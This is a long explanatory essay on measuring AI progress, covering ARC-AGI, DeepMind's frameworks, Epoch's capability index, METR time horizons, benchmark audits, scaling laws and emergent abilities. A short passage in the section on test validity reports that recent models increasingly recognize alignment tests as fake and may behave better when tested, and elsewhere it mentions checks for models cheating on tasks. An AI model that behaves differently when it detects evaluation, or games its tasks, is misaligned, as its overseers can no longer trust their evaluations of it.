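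Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an AI matches an educated adult at nine of the abilities but can't store any long-term memories. It would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, yet it would have to relearn its job every day. If we took the lowest of the ten scores instead of the average, the same AI would score 0%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale applies here too, since we can't determine from the AI itself which method to use.

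### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) rated a system's performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", separately from the range of tasks it could do, instead of combining the two in a single score. A chess program could be rated superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot general but only emerging. The paper offered terms for classifying systems but did not specify which tasks to test.

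*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) was an attempt to fill that gap. Shane Legg is one of its authors, but it doesn't use the 2007 formula. It lists ten faculties, eight of them basic, such as attention, learning and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testers would proceed in three stages:

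1. Give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that it can't have seen the answers.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the AI beats.

The result is a profile of ten percentages, with no overall score. If an AI beat 99% of people at nine faculties and 5% at the tenth, the profile would show the weakness clearly, but an average would partly hide it. The framework's authors expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some ordinary tasks that most people can do. Reporting the percentages separately avoids having to choose weights, although the choice of faculties is still open to argument. For example, this framework includes knowledge of the world as one part of the memory faculty, whereas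 *A Definition of AGI* treats acquired knowledge as one of its main groups of abilities.

The paper criticises both Chollet's test and that of Hendrycks and colleagues for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. But its own framework has produced no results. The profiles it shows are of three imaginary systems, and it says good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still largely missing. Until someone builds them, the framework can't show whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly.

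### How the results compare

Only the tests derived from Chollet's definition and from that of Hendrycks and colleagues have scores for successive models.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
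| *A Definition of AGI* | 27% (GPT-4) | 57% (GPT-5) |

Tests built from definitions of intelligence give different measures of how far AI had come at a given time. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI in August 2025. It scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which are both based on the same definition. So even people who agree on a definition can get very different results, because they still have to choose how hard to make the test.

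But tests based on either definition show that AI has advanced a great deal. They don't give a single rate of progress, because a percentage point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. Scores on the ARC tests have risen steeply partly because ARC Prize looks for puzzles that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so AI starts near zero on each new test.

Dates are easier to compare. After Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, it took AI about five years to score more than two thirds. On ARC-AGI-2, it took at most 15 months. On ARC-AGI-3, it took less than six months in the adapted setup and less than eight in the standard one. These times are very hard to reconcile with the view that AI is progressing slowly by Chollet's definition. They don't prove that progress is accelerating, because the later tests came out when models were already much better and companies were paying more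 attention to ARC.

That view was reasonable in mid-2024. Language models had become far more useful over the previous four years but had gained only five points on a test built from a carefully considered definition. The sceptics' best evidence therefore came from a definition of intelligence rather than from the lack of one. If all researchers had adopted Chollet's definition in 2020, they would probably have agreed for four years that progress was slow, and then been as surprised as Chollet was.

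## Indices and time horizons built without a definition

Chollet wrote a definition of intelligence and then designed puzzles to fit it. Researchers at Epoch AI and METR have measured progress without defining intelligence. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks into an index. METR times people on a set of tasks and uses those times to estimate how long a task AI can complete. If progress can't be measured without an agreed definition, these two measures should be erratic or contradict each other.

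### Joining benchmarks into one scale

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining benchmarks of different difficulty, which Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

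The method relies on models that have taken several tests. Suppose one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one. We can't compare their scores directly, but if a third model has taken both tests, its two scores suggest how much harder the hard test is.

Ho and colleagues assume that every score follows the same formula:

score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m. It is a latent capability, meaning that nobody observes it directly and researchers estimate it from scores on many tests.
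- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b.
- a_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a score between 0% and 100% along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, it predicts 1.5% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-5.

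Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The fit used no information about release dates or computing power, so the method does not force capability to rise over time. The best models' capability still rose in roughly a straight line.

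The benchmark scores don't completely determine the capability, difficulty and slope values. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. We could also double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope without changing any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore had to set a zero and a unit by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI now uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It intends this to be an interval scale, like Celsius, so that people can compare gains.

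Gains are comparable only if the S-shaped curve is the right one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has steps known to be equal, so a chart of progress may distort true capability. The scores alone can't rule this out, because someone could stretch the upper part of the capability scale, change the curves to match, and get exactly the same predictions with a different growth rate. Epoch AI also warns that things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth in points meant exponential growth in hours.

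### How fast the index has risen

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast that extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. They chose that date because it was about the worst possible time to make the forecast. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, that month, and every model that later set a record on the index was of this type. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year.

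The index had already begun to rise faster. Ho and colleagues used a computer to locate the bend in the trend line, which came out at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. This alone isn't strong evidence, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

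Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up in a way that is closer to forecasting. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They did this for four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
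- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools

On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

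WeirdML showed no acceleration. Companies may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions, or there may have been too little data, since its results covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

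By September 2026, Epoch AI put the growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Extending the reasoning-model trend to mid-November gave a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, a little below the leaders (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Then Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as reported on 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was the top of the prediction interval, and a score the trend wouldn't have reached until about April 2027. A forecaster who relied on the trend would have been too cautious in both September 2024 and September 2026.

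Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch AI refits all the scores whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In an early set of scores, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 points to 152.0, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better.

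### What one number hides

Ho and colleagues used one number to represent a model's capabilities because it was the simplest approach, though they don't believe that one number can capture everything a model can do. They then checked where the approach failed. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

The formula was less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in almost the same data and found one he called "Claudiness". Models that score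 high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

Two models with the same index can suit different jobs. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 155 points overall might have 160 in mathematics. But specialisation matters much less when we compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, because the later models are better at code, mathematics and images.

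Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any overall score depends on the choice of weights also applies to the index. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, although the questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The index doesn't measure skills such as folding laundry, so it wouldn't show whether progress in them was fast or slow.

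### Tasks measured in human hours

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. Its researchers introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) because they thought it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI model then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people:

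chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a model with a two-hour horizon has a predicted 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks, 73% on one-hour tasks and 27% on four-hour tasks.

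The formula has the same form as the one for the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate it from AI models' scores. METR's results are therefore in units that anyone can understand.

Time horizons are still easy to misread. AI is usually several times faster than people at tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

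The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, can be scored by a program, and don't involve dealing with difficult customers. The people METR times are new to the project, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day. METR has found that time horizons are growing exponentially in other fields too, but their lengths differ widely between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

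### Two versions and two growth rates

The first version of the benchmark had 170 tasks. Early in 2026, METR released version 1.1, which had 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could cheat. The new tasks changed the estimated pace of progress.

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
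|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their old results for both versions. For models released since 2023, the time horizon grew about 4.6-fold a year on the old tasks and 6.9-fold on the new ones. With the new tasks, the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For example, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

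METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had added tasks without a strict rule for choosing them, and it says the experience showed the importance of defining which tasks a benchmark should represent. This partly supports the sceptic, because a vague specification noticeably changed the measured speed of progress. But METR lacked a specification of its tasks, and a definition of intelligence wouldn't necessarily have supplied one. On both versions of the benchmark, horizons doubled every six months or less for models released since 2023.

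### The 16-hour ceiling

METR can measure a long horizon only if it has enough long tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. The results for strong models were therefore already imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve.

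On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that strong succeeds at most of the tasks, so the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of very long tasks or is longer than any of them. By August, METR hadn't published a time horizon for any newer model.

So no reliable METR measurements support the claim that the time horizon has kept doubling every four months since May 2026. But the measurements stopped because the models had become too good for the tasks. By December, METR's home page had an article saying that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

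For its next large study, METR relied on an index instead. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined how quickly Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving them. They interviewed employees and saw benchmark results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on that index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

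METR concluded overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

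The unreleased models also matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

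METR guesses that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's researchers using AI. If so, AI is already doing some of what Thorstad doubted, by making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but it is hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

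### How closely the two measures agree

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the others. The line was:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, between METR's two measurements of 138 and 214. Overall the R-squared was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well, with a median R-squared of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are also mainly software work.

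The two measures agree too well for both to be mostly noise, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had less in common. Any two things that rise over the same years will correlate. Among children aged four to fourteen, for example, height predicts vocabulary quite well, because older children are taller and know more words. AI companies likewise improve their models at many things at once, so a newer model tends to have both a higher index and a longer horizon. A harder test would be whether the index predicts the horizons of models released in the same month.

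Both measures also rely heavily on programming and other work that a computer can score, so both could rise quickly while other abilities lagged. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures also overlap. Its mathematics index includes FrontierMath, which is also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they don't provide three independent pieces of evidence.

### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

In March 2026 METR looked at code that recent AI models had written and that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to METR's *Notes*. The models hadn't had the feedback that programmers normally get from colleagues, so they might do better in practice. But code can pass the tests and still not be something anyone wants to use. METR also found that AI did much worse on METR's own kind of task when METR judged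 the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

Epoch AI began auditing benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. By 23 October it had looked at eight more. It rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and couldn't find enough information to rate the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to say how common serious faults are, but OpenAI had found similar problems in its review of SWE-bench Verified, so they are hardly rare.

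Tests of how a model behaves have an extra problem, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. In November METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, from tests of ability. They often recognize that the situation looks fake.

These faults affect claims about how capable AI is more than claims about how fast it is improving. If maintainers would accept half of the code that passes the tests both this year and next year, the benchmark would overstate how much usable code AI writes by a factor of two in both years, but it would show the right growth rate. It would exaggerate progress only if the accepted share were falling, for instance because companies had trained their models to satisfy the tests. To check this, researchers would have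 to ask maintainers to review code from models released in several different years.

### Costa's audit

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) makes the best empirical case for the sceptics. Costa planned to predict AI milestones from public data, found that this would require strong assumptions, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose systems that were historically important or relevant to the planned forecast, so the list isn't complete.

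Many forecasters want to relate a model's ability to the computing power used to train it, which requires models for which both are known. Costa found estimates of computing power for 43 of the 62 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven had both. Companies that keep their models closed rarely say how much computing power they used, and none of the audit's closed models from 2026 had an estimate. All 35 models with downloadable weights had estimates, but none had a METR horizon. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to assume that the gaps are random, because they depend largely on whether a model is closed.

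The evidence also comes from few sources, with METR's time-horizon programme producing 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted (73%). These 52 share the same tasks and methods, so an error in the tasks could affect all of them. Yet forecasters rely heavily on the programme. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

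Costa then compared the two versions of METR's benchmark, using seven systems that METR had measured on both. If the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount, plotting the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old would give a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. Anyone combining old and new results without adjusting them could mistake a change in the test for a change in AI.

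Adjusting the results isn't straightforward either. Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds the slope was 0.976, so the new test seemed to lower every model's score by about the same amount. In percentage points it was 1.312, so the new test seemed to spread the models further apart. Only six systems had scores on both tests, far too few to tell which description is better.

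These problems are serious, but they affect some forecasts much more than others. The gap in the data on computing power matters to forecasters who predict ability from computing power, but those who extend the time horizon by release date can use all 26 systems. The 73% figure also depends on how we count. Costa recorded horizons at both 50% and 80% success for the 26 systems, which would account for all 52 measurements. If we count each system once, METR's share falls to about 58%. Costa notes that the percentage describes the audit, not AI research as a whole. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, draws on dozens of benchmarks from many sources, though it has its own problems with shared subject matter. None of Costa's findings suggest that progress is slow, and it is faster on the newer version of METR's benchmark.

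Costa doesn't rule out forecasting, but describes a dated forecast as "a claim about a versioned measurement system", which holds only under stated conditions. "AI will be able to do a month's work by 2028" is too vague. A forecaster could instead predict that a model will reach a 50% horizon of 160 hours by the end of 2027, on a named version of a benchmark, with a fixed budget and fixed tools. People could check that forecast if the benchmark had enough long tasks, which METR's currently doesn't. Even if the forecast came true, AI might still be unable to do a month of someone's job.

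Costa argues that a target can be well defined and still be impossible to forecast from the public evidence. METR's time horizon, for example, has an exact operational definition, but METR can't measure it reliably above 16 hours, and its growth rate changed when METR changed the tasks. Costa proposes testing the same weak and strong systems from several companies on the old and new versions of every benchmark. Costa estimates that researchers would need about 31 such systems, instead of seven, to detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1 between METR's two versions.

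## Training experiments: what can be predicted before a model is built

Costa found only seven AI systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. AI companies can get much better data by training dozens of small models that differ only in size. They can then use the trend in the results to estimate how a larger model should perform before paying to train it. If AI were unpredictable because intelligence has no agreed definition, these estimates should fail.

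### Scaling laws

Companies first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30. If the probability were always 50%, the loss would be 0.69.

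Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that this loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to 1.5 billion. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% if there was enough data, while changing the network's shape had little effect.

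Hoffmann, Borgeaud and Mensch (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that covers model size and data together:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
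- A and a determine how much loss a small model adds and how quickly that falls as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for a small amount of data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should have a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which takes about 100 times the computing power, the loss should be 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.153 = 2.13. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token would then rise from about 8% to 12%. Under these estimates, it can't exceed about 16% with any number of parameters or amount of data.

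These formulas have contained expensive errors. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. They then trained Chinchilla with similar computing power to an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter as many parameters, and Chinchilla did better. The constants Hoffmann's team published were also inaccurate, because their fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the reported margins of error were narrow enough to require about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had done fewer than 500.

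Researchers disagree even about what counts as a parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares three ways of counting parameters and finds that the fitted constants hardly change.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which wasn't in the training data. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The final loss was very close to the prediction. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

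A predictable loss doesn't make particular abilities predictable, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and any one skill may affect it very little. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and a model's loss on those tokens is 2.30. If the model learned to add perfectly, its overall loss would fall by only 0.0000023. A low loss doesn't guarantee a useful product either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

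OpenAI also tried to predict an ability directly. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The forecasts were good for five of the six difficulty groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would be most likely to appear suddenly, because it couldn't estimate success rates for problems that small models almost never solve.

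OpenAI admitted that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which checks whether a model can tell a bad bet from an unlucky one, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of small models.

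Experts also misjudged why models were failing. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without a significant change in design.

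Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent emergent abilities to the scoring. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first, so neither gives partial credit.

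Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each step independently with probability p. It then completes the whole task with probability p^10.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first column rises steadily, but the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. On 100 such tasks, the model that gets half the steps right has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look as if it had no ability.

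Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how much of each answer was wrong, performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks just by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

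*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes what may be a real case of the ten-step problem. Of the 19 models tested, those trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored near zero. The researchers used the weaker models to predict how the five best would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The researchers suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

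If a jump comes only from scoring, a forecaster can predict it by tracking the success rate p at each step and calculating p^10. But small errors in p become larger errors in the predicted score. A forecaster who expects 90% success at each step will predict a score of 35%, but the true score would be 28% if the model reached 88% and 43% if it reached 92%. The jump can also matter in practice. A program that transfers money is useless if it gets nine digits out of ten right, so it could become useful suddenly even though the model had improved gradually.

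### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also appeared suddenly on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps they examined on such tasks also disappeared when they scored the probabilities a model gave to each option.

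Scoring methods that give partial credit don't always remove the threshold at which performance starts to improve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tried two such methods on two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. Performance still began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level. Because researchers can predict the loss, they may be able to predict when a model will reach such a threshold, but only after they have seen it in similar models.

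Part of the unpredictability comes from chance during training. A network starts with random parameters, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models with the same data and settings can show a sudden jump or steady improvement depending on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Suppose 20% of training runs learn a skill at one model size and 80% at the next. The chance of learning it has risen gradually, but a company that trains one model of each size may see the skill appear suddenly. The researchers used toy models and partly reset language models because training many large ones would cost too much, so it isn't clear how much chance matters in the biggest models. If it matters as much there, even the best possible forecast of whether a model will learn a skill could only be a probability.

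*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which strict scoring does not easily explain. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

### Predicting scores on tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or jumped. Their standard was fairly strict, since they required a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation. But they also found that small changes to a test could change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose smoothly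 in one study and went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by controlling the training themselves. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to each of twelve benchmarks:

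−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any model used in the fit. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

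Bengio and colleagues estimate that computing power for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a 6.7-fold increase is about 14 months of growth. Predicting that far ahead is useful for planning the next model but of little use for forecasting AI in 2030. Krajewski and colleagues also left out models that scored less than five points above chance when they fitted the formula, so their results don't show that we can predict when a model will first score clearly above chance.

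*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network, which uses a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens to predict its later scores. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on kinds of models and tasks that weren't in its training data.

Some apparent unpredictability comes from careless experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as how quickly the model learns. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so researchers who try too few combinations may conclude there is no pattern. Even with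 careful tuning, small errors grow when researchers extend the curve to much larger models.

The same paper relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their designs differ. So abilities may depend on loss in an orderly way even when researchers can't predict which abilities a given loss will bring.

### Reasoning models

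The models that have recently raised Epoch AI's index fastest go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes an S-shaped curve for this stage:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with computing power C. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, M is the computing power that takes it halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run that took 100,000 hours of chip time, and the rest of the run followed it closely. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings.

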